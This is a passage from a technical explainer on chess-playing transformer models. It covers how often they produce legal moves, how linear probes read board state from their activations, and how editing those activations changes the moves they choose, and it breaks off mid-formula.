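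Toshniwal and colleagues ran the same ending-square tests on networks that can't look freely through the whole game. In one version of GPT-2, each layer can attend only to the latest 50 tokens, which in UCI is 25 moves, or 12 or 13 by each player. The test prefixes are at least twice that long. Two other designs, Reformer and Performer, approximate full attention with less computation. Reformer uses hashing to decide which tokens attend to one another, and Performer estimates the full attention pattern with random features. The LSTM has a fixed-size memory and no attention.

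| Network | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full attention | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| GPT-2, 50-token window | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% (doubtful) |
| Reformer | 71.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |

The figures are legal-move accuracy in End-Actual. The doubtful figure may be a copying error, because the published results for the window model and Performer at that size are identical on all five measures. Performer's separately reported error counts are consistent with its 95.8% accuracy, so the window model's result is more likely the one missing.

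Full attention does best at every size, beating the window model by 4 to 7 points where the comparison is reliable. Some of the gaps in the table have causes other than missing history. The LSTM has only 24 to 32 million parameters, against GPT-2's 85 million, and Reformer was hard to train, with its training loss on the largest set starting to rise after only a couple of epochs. With 200,000 games, Performer made 8 movement errors to GPT-2's 1, but less than twice as many errors of other kinds. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that partial attention makes it harder to find the earlier moves that identify the piece on the starting square.

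The game's history matters so much because the model has to reconstruct the current position, which determines the legal moves, from the text. If a piece last moved forty moves ago, the move that put it on its square is forty moves back. If a piece has never moved, no token mentions it leaving its square, and the model can infer that White's knight is still on b1 only if no move in the game has left b1 or captured there.

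A network could get around this by keeping a complete board at each token, updated from the board at the previous token. The LSTM's design suits that approach, but it did worst with the two smaller training sets. A transformer can't do it for long, because each update uses one of its 12 layers. But it can take longer steps, because a vector 50 tokens back may already contain a summary of the 50 tokens before it. Four such steps would cover the longest test prefix. This may be why the window model loses several points instead of collapsing.

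Karvonen's models have a similar limit and can't process very long games in full. He reports that they can still make legal moves in a longer game if its beginning is cut off. He stopped games at turn 90.

### Legality rates since 2024

Later models reach higher rates. Karvonen's 8-layer model played legal moves 99.6% of the time and his 16-layer model 99.8%. In a separate test, he sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions instead of taking the model's top choice, and the rates were 99.8% and 99.9%. These models were trained on 80 times as many games as Toshniwal's largest set contained, but Karvonen's tests are also easier in some ways. The model chooses which piece to move, so it can avoid moving a queen that has only one legal square. The tests also count opening moves and pawn moves.

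Balogh and Jelasity tested all their models on 10,000 unseen games. Among the models trained only to predict the next token, the legal-move rate rose from 96.34% with 500,000 random games to 99.14% with 2 million and 99.86% with 10 million. The model trained on 16 million Lichess games reached 99.85%. The amount of data affects this rate far more than whether the players were trying to win. Their model trained on 500,000 Millionbase games got 96.40%, slightly below the 97.7% of Toshniwal's model, which had fewer than half as many games from the same collection. But Toshniwal's model only had to predict the destination square, and it trained for up to ten passes through its data, while Balogh and Jelasity's trained for three.

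Some strong chess transformers provide no evidence of how often they would choose legal moves unaided, because a chess program removes illegal moves before the model chooses. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes one whose moves are all legal for that reason.

Copying whole memorised games doesn't explain how Karvonen's model reached 99.8%. Karvonen compared a random sample of 100 games played by the model with its 16 million training games. By the tenth turn, after 20 moves in total, every sampled game differed from all of the training games. With a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the model's games could still match a training game for longer. Toshniwal's results on unseen prefixes also rule out copying whole games as the explanation.

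Memorized openings can still lower the average error rate. Lichess games in this collection last about 70 moves, so the first 20 make up more than a quarter of them. If the model made all of those from memory without a mistake, an overall error rate of 0.2% would mean 0.28% in the rest of the game, which is still very low for move sequences the model had never seen. The comparison doesn't rule out that the model remembers smaller patterns. A new game is full of familiar fragments, such as a castled king behind three pawns, and a rule of thumb for each could produce many legal moves without a record of the whole board.

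### What an average hides

Rules that rarely apply have little effect on the average legality rate. In Marosi and Antal's data, check comes up in about 7% of positions, and the model with no training signal in those positions put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check. If it played perfectly everywhere else, about 3.4% of its sampled moves would be illegal. Its legality rate would be almost 97%, in line with the smaller models of 2026, even though it was never trained to follow the most important restriction in the game. Castling rights and en passant come up even less often, so getting them wrong every time could lower a model's legality rate by only a fraction of a percentage point.

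Even a small error rate adds up over a game. If each move independently has probability e of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For the Lichess model, e is 0.0015, so about 10% of games would contain an illegal move if the model made 70 moves in each.

Balogh and Jelasity also had each model play both sides, starting from 1,000 ten-move openings, and counted the games in which it broke a rule. Predicting the end of the game too early counted as a violation. The table compares these results with the formula's estimate for a game of average length in each training set.

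| Training games | Legal moves | Average length in moves | Games with an illegal move, by the formula | Games with a violation when the model played alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 97 | 97% | 62% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 97 | 57% | 56% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 97 | 13% | 26% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40% | 75 | 94% | 76% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 81 | 17% | 32% |
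| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 70 | 10% | 43% |

The weakest models do better than the formula predicts when they choose every move themselves. They may stay in positions they handle well, whereas the positions in the test games come from other players' moves. The models with the highest legality rates do worse than predicted, but some of their violations have little to do with the board. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly by resignation, and the model has learned to stop early too. In a similar test in which a program corrected White's illegal moves, this model ended games wrongly about seven times as often as it made illegal moves.

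Where the errors occur matters as much as how many there are. The Lichess model trained on the full set of legal continuations played 99.98% legal moves on the test games, the best rate of all 24 models, and the formula predicts an illegal move in about 1.4% of its games. When it played alone, it made an illegal move in 91.6% of games. Training games never exceed 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many of the models trained this way become extremely unreliable beyond that length. Ordinary test games hardly ever reach such positions, so the average legality rate does not reveal these failures. Soundness requires a valid move after every valid sequence, including those nobody would normally play, and an opponent trying to cause an illegal move can steer the game into such sequences.

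## Reading each square with a linear probe

When a model moves a bishop through its own pawn on g2, the move alone doesn't show whether the network lost track of the pawn or failed to apply the rule that pawns block bishops. Researchers can use a probe to look for the pawn in the network's activations. Probes work even on models trained without piece letters, and they can cover all 64 squares, including those that hold pawns or the opponent's pieces.

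### One classifier per square

Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for every square at every layer. For square i and layer l, the formula is

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l))

A(l) is the network's activation after layer l, a vector of 512 numbers. W(i, l) is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six per side). The weighted sum of the numbers in A(l), using the weights in a column, is the score for that column. The softmax function converts the 13 scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all 13.

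A toy version makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the vector had three numbers instead of 512, and f1 could only be empty or hold a bishop or knight of the side to move. The weights might be:

| | Empty | My bishop | My knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on first number | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on second number | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Weight on third number | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the running example, White still has a bishop on f1. If the activation is (2, −1, 1), "my bishop" scores 2×1 + (−1)×0 + 1×1 = 3, while "empty" scores −1 and "my knight" scores 1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 86.7%, 1.6% and 11.7%, so the probe predicts "my bishop". By White's next turn, the bishop has moved to b5. If the activation is now (−2, 0, 1), the same weights give "empty" a probability of 93.6%. The weights don't change after training, so any change in the prediction must come from the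 activation.

Karvonen fitted the probe weights in five passes over 10,000 games and scored the probes on another 10,000. The language model had not trained on any of these games. Each square's table contains 6,656 weights, so a set of 64 tables contains about 426,000. Each layer needs two sets, one for positions with White to move and one for positions with Black to move.

### Choosing which token to read

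The network produces a new activation at every token, but the board changes only once per move. Karvonen's models write "Nf3" one character at a time. After "Nf", the knight is still on g1 if we count only completed moves, but the partial move shows that it will leave, so neither the old board nor the new one is clearly the right label. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues give this as one reason for reading the activation at the full stop after each move number in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). In the running example, this is the full stop in "4.", where all six moves are complete and the network is about to predict the first character of White's next move. Full stops come only before White's moves, so probes for Black's turn have to read a different character, and the space after White's move would be the natural counterpart.

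Linear probes find little information about the board at some characters, so the network doesn't seem to keep a linearly readable board at every point in the text. It may build one mainly where it has to choose a move.

UCI notation has no full stops, so Balogh and Jelasity apply the probe at the last token of each move. This is normally the destination square, such as h6 in h7h6. In a promotion such as e7e8q, it is the letter that names the new piece. A separate program identifies the tokens that end a move, so the results don't depend on whether the language model can identify them.

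### Allowing for the easy squares

At the best layer, Karvonen's probes identify the contents of more than 99% of squares:

| Network | Trained | Untrained | Misread squares per board, trained | Misread squares per board, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% | 0.58 | 16.0 |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% | 0.26 | 16.2 |

A probe can reach 75% on a network with random weights because many squares are easy to guess. After the six moves of the example, 12 squares have changed, so guessing that every piece is still where it started gets 52 of 64 right, or 81%. Late in the game, when perhaps eight pieces remain, guessing "empty" for every square gets 56 right, or 88%. Even an untrained network's activations reflect how far into the text the current token is, so a probe can use them to estimate the stage of the game and favour the better guess. The useful range of accuracy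 is therefore about 75% to 100%, and training the 16-layer network cuts the probe's error from 25.3% to 0.4%.

Karvonen also scored each type of piece separately, using a measure called F1. For "my knight", precision is the share of squares labelled that way that really hold one, and recall is the share of real knights that the probe finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. A probe that answered "empty" everywhere would find no knights and score 0, so empty squares can't raise the score. These are the results at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer one:

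| Piece | Mine, 8 layers | Opponent's, 8 layers | Mine, 16 layers | Opponent's, 16 layers | Mine, untrained 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.519 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.489 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.635 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.569 |
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.684 |

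Every piece type scores at least 0.97 on the trained networks. The probes do better on the pieces of the player to move than on the opponent's, except for pawns in the 16-layer network. On average, the shortfall from a perfect score is two to three times as large for the opponent's pieces. The opponent moved last, so the newest change on the board is usually to one of their pieces, and the network may not have fully encoded it. Or the network may represent the other player's pieces more accurately because one of them is about to move.

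Leaving out empty squares isn't enough to remove the easy cases. In the untrained column, the probe still scores 0.64 to 0.68 on kings and rooks, because they often stay near their corners or on their starting squares. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ignored both empty squares and any piece still on its starting square. The trained network's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, while a probe on an untrained network scored 0.26, so the trained network's high accuracy doesn't come from the easy squares.

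The same caution applies to Karvonen's heat maps, which colour each square by the probe's probability that a certain piece is there. In one map, the black king's probability is close to zero on White's side of the board. Black kings seldom go there, so a probe could learn this from how often they occupy each square, without using any information from the network.

### The rest of the position

A player also needs to know about castling rights and en passant. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes on these and other properties at layer 6 of the 8-layer design:

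| Property | F1, trained | F1, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Castling still allowed | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| A pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Castling rights disappear as the game goes on, so a probe can mostly predict them from the stage of the game. En passant is a better test, because the right to capture lasts one turn and the notation doesn't mark it. The perfect score for check is less impressive, because PGN puts a plus sign after a checking move and the probe reads the activation only a few characters later.

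The probes do worst on properties that depend on the relations between several pieces. Pins limit which moves are legal, yet the network almost always writes legal moves. The choice between writing Nbd2 and Nd2 depends on a second knight. Karvonen and colleagues conclude only that the network doesn't seem to represent these properties linearly, and leave open whether it represents them in another form. The low scores could also be due to timing, because at the full stop the network hasn't yet selected a piece, and it could detect a second knight after writing "N".

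### From squares to whole boards

One misread square can make an illegal move look legal, so the share of boards with all 64 squares correct also matters. Square accuracy puts a lower bound on this share. At 99.6% accuracy, the probes misread an average of 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 squares per board. Each board with an error has at least one misread square, so at most 25.6% of boards contain an error and at least 74.4% are entirely correct.

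If errors were independent, the share of correct boards would be 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%. But a misplaced piece produces two errors. A probe that still places the knight on g1 after it has moved to f3 gets both squares wrong. If all errors came in such pairs, 87% of boards would be correct.

| Square accuracy | Misread squares per board | Correct boards, minimum | Correct boards, independent errors | Correct boards, errors in pairs |
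|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (16 layers) | 0.256 | 74.4% | 77% | 87% |
| 99.1% (8 layers) | 0.576 | 42.4% | 56% | 71% |

Half a percentage point of square accuracy makes a large difference to the share of boards that are entirely correct. Because of rounding, a reported 99.6% could be anything from 99.55% to 99.65%, which puts the minimum share between 71% and 78%. The accuracies are averages over complete games. Probes should get nearly every board right when only two or three moves have been played, so the share of correct boards in long games is probably lower than the table suggests.

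### Where in the network the board appears

Karvonen trained probes at every layer and found that accuracy peaks at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer one, three quarters of the way through each. This surprised him, since one might expect a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The 8-layer network reaches 99.1% in six layers, but the 16-layer network takes about twice as many to reach a similar accuracy.

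Training scores only the final prediction, so it doesn't push the network to work out the board in early layers. The deeper network also represents the board more accurately, and may need its extra layers to do so. Probes for the players' ratings, by contrast, are most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill in parallel with the board and combines the two late, when it selects a move.

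Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) studied a UCI model layer by layer in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, published in the journal *AI*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network with 768-number vectors on 94 million Lichess games, about six times as many as Karvonen used. Its recommended moves are legal 99.9% of the time. Their probes distinguish the same 13 possible contents of a square. They trained separate probes for each square, each layer and each of five points in the text: White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination and the promotion letter. The probe data came from about 120,000 games, and a full set of probes took about eight hours to train on a laptop graphics card.

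| Layer | Square accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings (before layer 1) | 78% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 95% |
| 9 | 94% |
| 10 and 11 | 93% |
| 12 | 94% |

Davis and colleagues don't report a score for an untrained network, but their score for the embeddings can serve as a substitute. Each embedding contains only the current token and its position in the text, because no attention layer has yet brought in earlier moves. A probe can therefore get 78% of squares right without access to the game's history, close to Karvonen's 75%. Accuracy rises by 17 points in total, 12 of them by layer 3, and hardly changes from layer 6 on.

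The peak of 95% means about three misread squares per board, far more than in Karvonen's networks, although this model has the higher legality rate. The choice of test positions may explain much of the difference. Davis and colleagues took activations from the last five tokens of each game, when the network has the most moves to account for, whereas Karvonen's test positions also include openings. Nearly every game reaches the tenth move but few end there, so the Davis sample contains too few early positions, despite the paper's argument that variation in game length makes it represent each stage in proportion to how often games reach it. Their probes also read activations mid-move, and their model has to infer piece types that SAN would name.

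### "Mine" and "yours" or White and Black

Linear probes had trouble with fixed colours in Othello, for a reason that a short calculation shows. Suppose a probe has to work out a piece's colour from two numbers in the activation. One, m, is +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The other, t, is +1 on White's turn and −1 on Black's. The piece is white if m and t are equal. A linear probe computes a·m + b·t + c, with fixed weights a, b and c. Its scores average c over the two cases where the piece is white, and also over the two where it is black. No choice of weights can therefore score both white cases above both black cases, so the probe can't separate the colours.

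Karvonen uses separate sets of probes for White's and Black's turns, which removes this problem because t no longer varies within a set. With White to move, "mine" and "white" are the same label, so his 99.6% would be possible whether the network stored pieces as mine and yours or as white and black. The evidence for mine and yours comes from Karvonen and colleagues' report that linear probes on chess models failed when the labels were white and black.

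The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which searches activations for recurring directions without using labels, and found another sign that the network represents the board from the mover's side. One direction appears to respond to an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank (e7 on White's turn, e2 on Black's). Representing the board this way could let the network use the same computation for both players. But the researchers matched this direction to its description by inspecting examples, so this evidence is only suggestive.

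Davis and colleagues avoided the mine/yours labels, arguing that White and Black play chess very differently. But each of their probes for ordinary moves covers only one point in the turn cycle, so the choice of labels made no difference there, as in Karvonen's sets.

The preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) also tests whether the network stores colour and piece type separately, in an analysis that the journal version omits. It uses one set of probes trained on colour alone and another trained on type alone. The direction for "white knight" on a square was close to the sum of the directions for "white" and "knight". A network could represent 12 kinds of piece efficiently in this way. However, the result is weaker evidence of separate storage than it looks, because classifiers trained on the same activations with overlapping labels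 would tend to resemble one another anyway.

### Lower scores at the final layer

Balogh and Jelasity's probes differ from Karvonen's in two important ways. They read the network's last layer instead of its best one, and they label pieces as white or black on every turn. The researchers trained each probe on 50,000 games from the language model's own training set and tested it on 15,000 games that neither the model nor the probe had seen. Besides square accuracy, they report piece accuracy, which counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe says hold one. These are the results for the models trained only to predict the next token:

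| Training games | Square accuracy | Piece accuracy | Misread squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 10.1 |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8% | 78.6% | 5.3 |
| Random, 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 2.9 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 90.1% | 74.7% | 6.3 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 96.4% | 88.6% | 2.3 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 97.0% | 91.8% | 1.9 |

The gap between the accuracy columns shows how much empty squares can inflate overall accuracy. For the smallest random set, the probes are right on 84% of all squares but only 60% of piece squares. The gap also widens during a game. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes became steadily worse at placing pieces in later positions, while square accuracy stayed high because the board was emptying. They tried weighting errors on piece squares 2 to 20 times as heavily in training, but this improved piece accuracy only slightly.

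Every misread square either holds a piece or is misclassified as holding one, so one can convert between the two measures. For the Lichess model, 1.9 misread squares per board and a piece error rate of 8.2% imply that about 24 squares count towards piece accuracy in an average position. If the same number applied to Karvonen's networks, their piece accuracy would be roughly 98.9% with 16 layers and 97.6% with 8, so his advantage would remain even when empty squares don't count.

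The gap has several possible causes. In the network that Davis and colleagues studied, accuracy at the last layer was only about a point below its peak, so reading the last layer may account for a small part of the gap. White and black labels are harder for a linear probe if the network stores pieces as "mine" and "yours", but a piece's type and square often reveal its colour, since a pawn on e2 is nearly always white and a rook on a8 is usually black. Notation matters too, because the input to Karvonen's models includes a letter whenever a piece other than a pawn moves. Testing both sets of labels at every layer of one network would separate the effects of layer and encoding.

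Balogh and Jelasity describe their probes as comparable in accuracy to Karvonen's, and in some cases better. Among their models, this is true only of probes trained jointly with the network, a method that also trains the network to make the board readable. With 2 million games or more, these probes classified at least 99.8% of squares correctly, compared with 99.1% for Karvonen's 8-layer network. With the two sets of 500,000 games, they classified only 98.3% and 98.8% correctly. Because the board was one of the training targets, these results don't show that next-token training alone produces an equally readable board.

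### What a readable board establishes

Attention and feed-forward layers both begin by rescaling the residual stream and taking weighted sums of it, which is essentially what a linear probe does. If a probe can extract the position of the bishop on f1 after layer 6, layer 7 could also extract it in one step. But the network may not use that information. Davis and colleagues warn that a probe may pick up incidental correlations that play no part in the network's output.

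Part of a probe's success can also come from its own training. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels have no meaning, a high score shows that the probe can memorise them, so the researcher compares it with the probe's score on the real task. A chess version might randomly assign one of the 13 possible contents of a square to every possible move, so that h7h6 always meant "rook", and train the probe to predict the label of the latest move. Probing an untrained network instead measures how much of the board a probe can guess from the input and the network's design. Karvonen's test on unseen games limits how much memorisation can help, but doesn't rule it out, because games share openings and common patterns.

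An accurate reading also does not prove that the network stores the position itself. The activation might instead contain a summary of the moves from which a weighted sum happens to recover most squares. Davis and colleagues tested this by comparing different move sequences that lead to the same arrangement of pieces. They measured how closely the activations point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity between sequences with the same final board exceeded the average for unrelated sequences by 0.04 at the embeddings and by 0.70 at layer 12. We would expect this result if the network stores the position regardless of the moves that led to it.

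The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, however, because it used only positions that at least ten different sequences had reached. These probably come mostly from openings where players made the same moves in a different order. Such sequences share many moves as well as a final board, so a network that only summarised the moves would also give them similar activations. A harder test would compare them with sequences that share just as many moves but lead to a different position.

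Probe accuracy is also only loosely related to how often the models play legal moves. Between an eighth and a quarter of the boards read from Karvonen's 16-layer network contain an error, on the assumptions above, yet only 0.2% of its moves are illegal. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model plays 99.85% legal moves, although the probe misreads about two squares per position. Many of those squares may not matter for the move chosen. For example, misreading a rook on a1 wouldn't affect whether a bishop can move from f1 to b5. The network may also store some pieces correctly but in a way that a weighted sum can't recover, or it may choose many moves without using the board that the probe reads. The models trained on 500,000 random games and 500,000 Millionbase games have almost the same legality rate, but their piece accuracies are 60.1% and 74.7%. Each was tested on its own kind of game, and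 random positions may be harder to read or leave more legal moves to choose from, so this comparison can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

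## Editing the internal board and watching the moves change

Editing the activations can test whether a network uses the board that a probe reads. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out the logic. The experimenter starts with an activation from which the probe reads the true board, B, and alters it until the probe reads a board, B′, that differs on one square. The network's predictions should then shift towards moves legal on B′ if it relies on this representation to choose its moves, and stay roughly the same if it doesn't.

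A probe can read the board accurately even if edits based on it fail to change the model's moves as expected, a problem Davis and colleagues call the "causal gap". Nanda and colleagues' earlier edits to an Othello model did change its moves as expected, and Karvonen applied the method to chess in 2024.

### Deleting the piece that is about to move

Many changes to a chess position would reveal very little. In the running example, the rook on a1 has no legal move, so White would have the same 36 legal moves whether or not an edit deleting it had worked. Karvonen therefore deletes a piece that matters to the next move, as he explains in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*.

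He gives the model a game record and takes its most likely character at each step until it has written a move. In his example, the model moves a white pawn from c2 to c3. He then removes the c2 pawn from a copy of the position in a chess program, and subtracts the vector for "my pawn" on c2 from the network's residual stream. He leaves the game record unchanged. With this edit in place, he samples five new moves at temperature 1, which means drawing each character with the probability the model gives it. He measures the edit's success by the share of these moves that are legal on the board without the pawn.

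The formula for the edit is

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the residual stream after some layer, and x′ is what the next layer receives. The vector p is the column of 512 weights that the c2 probe uses to score "my pawn", rescaled to length 1. The number α sets the size of the edit and is negative for a deletion. Karvonen also added vectors in this way to raise or lower the model's playing strength.

Subtracting a piece's vector removes the evidence for that piece but doesn't necessarily mark the square as empty, as the toy probe for f1 shows. The activation (2, −1, 1) scored 3 for "my bishop", whose weights were 1, 0 and 1. Subtracting twice those weights leaves (0, −1, −1), and the bishop's score falls to −1. But "empty" also scores −1, while "my knight" still scores 1, so the probe would now identify the piece on f1 as a knight.

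Karvonen tried to fix this by also adding the "empty" vector, but that lowered the success rate. He doesn't explain why. The "empty" direction may partly reflect the stage of the game, since squares empty out as play goes on, so adding it would disturb more than one square.

### Where the edit goes in

Karvonen edits several layers in the same run. His best settings were layers 4 to 7 with a scale of 1.5 for the 8-layer model, and layers 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 with a scale of 2.0 for the 16-layer model. His published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, counts layers from 0, so if these settings follow the code, he edits the last four layers of the smaller model.

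One reason to edit more than one layer is that later layers could undo a single edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes this problem for Othello, where the original edits changed only the latest token, so later layers could use attention to recover information about the true board from earlier tokens. Karvonen's code subtracts the vector at every token of the game, which should reduce the problem. It can't eliminate it, because the earlier tokens still contain the moves, and the layers after an edit could use them to partly rebuild the position.

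Editing every token has a drawback too, because some of the changes don't correspond to removing the piece. If the piece to delete is a knight that reached f3 on turn 2, the code also subtracts "my knight on f3" at tokens from turn 1, when f3 was empty. And if the network stores pieces as mine and yours, subtracting "my pawn" to delete a white pawn subtracts a black pawn at the tokens where Black is to move.

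In the code, the test uses only positions from the first 30 turns with White to move. It skips a position if the model's top move is illegal or moves the king, because a legal position must have a king. With the settings in the published version, the 5,000 positions come from at most 200 games, so many are adjacent positions from the same game. The code is also meant to skip edited boards with no legal moves, but it mistakenly uses the original board to decide. The test may therefore have been impossible to pass in a few positions, such as those where only the deleted piece could get White out of check.

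### Results over 5,000 positions

| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

When the chess program removes a piece but the model's internal board is not edited, about 59% of the sampled moves are illegal, mostly because the model keeps moving the removed piece. The other 41% or so are moves by other pieces. After the internal board is edited, more than 90% of the moves are legal without the removed piece.

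The edited models also make many more moves that are illegal on the original board. In Karvonen's example, a white queen moves from d3 to c2. White's own pawn occupies c2 in the real game, so the move is legal only if that pawn is removed.

### Could the edit only be suppressing one move?

The right-hand column of the table could also be explained without an internal board. Subtracting the c2-pawn vector may just make the model less likely to write moves by that pawn. The remaining moves would be ones the unedited model was already likely to write, and nearly all of those are legal on both boards. The legal rate would then rise to almost 100% on the edited board and stay near 99.9% on the original one.

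Suppressing the pawn's moves can't by itself explain the fall to 85.4%, but the edit might both suppress those moves and damage the activations more generally. Such damage would produce illegal moves, most of which should be illegal on both boards because the boards differ by only one piece. It should therefore lower the two rates by about the same amount.

By Karvonen's figures, of every 1,000 moves the edited 16-layer model makes, 146 are illegal on the original board and 80 are illegal on the edited one. At most 80 of the 146 can be illegal on both boards, so at least 66, or 6.6% of all moves, are legal only because the piece was deleted. The true figure is higher if some moves are legal only on the original board, as when the edit fails and the model moves the deleted piece anyway. With 20 such moves, it would be 86 in 1,000.

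This subtraction works only if both columns describe the same set of moves. They do, because the code checks every sampled move against both boards.

| | 16 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal on the original board | 14.6% | 18.2% |
| Illegal on the edited board | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Legal only with the piece gone, at least | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Legal only with the piece gone, at most | 14.6% | 18.2% |
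| The same for the unedited model, at most | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For the 16-layer model, 6.6% of 25,000 sampled moves is about 1,650. The unedited model can have produced at most about 25 such moves, because hardly any of its moves were illegal on the original board.

At least 45% of the moves that are illegal on the original board become legal once the deleted piece is removed (47% for the 8-layer model), which general damage doesn't explain well. If the edit had weakened the representation of all White's pieces equally, White's illegal moves would have landed on or passed through a dozen or so different pieces, and the deleted one would account for only a small share of the errors.

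Up to 85.4 points of the 92.0% success rate come from moves that are legal on both boards, and suppression could explain all of those. Even a perfect edit might not produce many more moves that depend on the deletion, because returning to a square that another piece has just left is often a poor move. But we can't tell from the published rates how close this edit comes to a perfect one.

The 6.6% also includes different kinds of move. Some enter or cross the vacated square, like the queen move to c2, while others may differ only in how SAN writes them. Suppose that in the running example the model's top move is Nc3, and Karvonen deletes the knight on b1. On the original board "Nd2" is ambiguous because either knight could move there, and the code counts ambiguous moves as illegal. On the edited board only the knight on f3 remains, so "Nd2" is correct. A model that wrote "Nd2" instead of "Nfd2"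 for this reason would be responding to the absence of the other knight. That would be good evidence that the edit registered, but it wouldn't show whether the model treats b1 as an empty square.

After a successful edit, the later layers respond in roughly the right way, so there must be a path from the probe's directions to the choice of move. The edit doesn't show how much the network relies on that path in ordinary predictions, rather than on other information in the residual stream, because subtracting a vector at several layers and at every token may produce activations that never occur in an ordinary game.

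### Editing one layer at a time

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model at a single layer, with a larger scale to make up for the missing layers.

| Layer edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing only the best layer comes within five points of the 90.4% that Karvonen got by editing several. His caption calls this layer 4, while his table labels it 5, as above. The caption probably counts from 0, as the code does, so both labels would mean the fifth layer.

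Two of the rates are well below the model's 41.0% with no edit. The edit at layer 1 must be disrupting the model's play, because the rate there is 7.7%. If later layers simply rebuilt the deleted piece from the moves, the rate would stay near 41%. The probes are less accurate in the early layers, so their vectors are less reliable for locating where the piece is stored, and the larger scale increases the effect of any error in direction.

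At the other end, the rate for layer 8 is only 1.5 points above the unedited rate. After that layer, the network only turns the residual stream into probabilities. Editing works much better in the middle of the network, where later layers can still act on the change, which suggests that the "my pawn" vector may not act directly on the output as an instruction not to move the pawn. This is also consistent with the best layer for editing, the fifth, coming before the best layer for reading the board, the sixth, because an edit needs both an accurate direction and enough remaining layers to use it.

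This argument depends on which moves the table counts. The code records the legality of the sampled moves and, separately, of the model's single most likely move, and Karvonen doesn't say which he used here. The experiment deletes the piece that the unedited model is most likely to move. If the table counts most likely moves, the rate without an edit would therefore be close to zero, and 42.5% at the last layer would be a substantial effect. But Karvonen compares the table's results with the rate for several layers, which comes from sampled moves, and this suggests that the table uses sampled moves too.

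### Side effects and the size of the edit

In Karvonen's heat maps for the c2 example, the edit removes the c2 pawn from the probe's output but also makes White's other pawns less distinct. Evidently, either the directions for pawns on different squares overlap or the network derives one pawn's representation partly from the others. Either would cause some errors on squares other than c2, and these errors are part of why the success rate is no higher than 92%. Karvonen says it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures come from a crude edit and how many from a poor internal board.

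If the scale of the edit is too small, the model makes the same moves as before, and if it is too large, the model writes random characters. To estimate how well the edit could work, Karvonen tried a range of scales in each position. In about 98% of positions, at least one scale gave legal moves.

The 98% figure overstates how reliably the edit works. Choosing the scale this way requires knowing which moves are legal on the edited board, and having several attempts helps even if no scale is better than another. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 99% of the time. The figure does show that in nearly all positions, the edit works at one or more of the scales tried.

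He also tried setting the scale automatically, by choosing the score that the probe should give the deleted piece after the edit. With A for the activation, P for the probe's vector, V for the edit vector and t for the target score, the scale is

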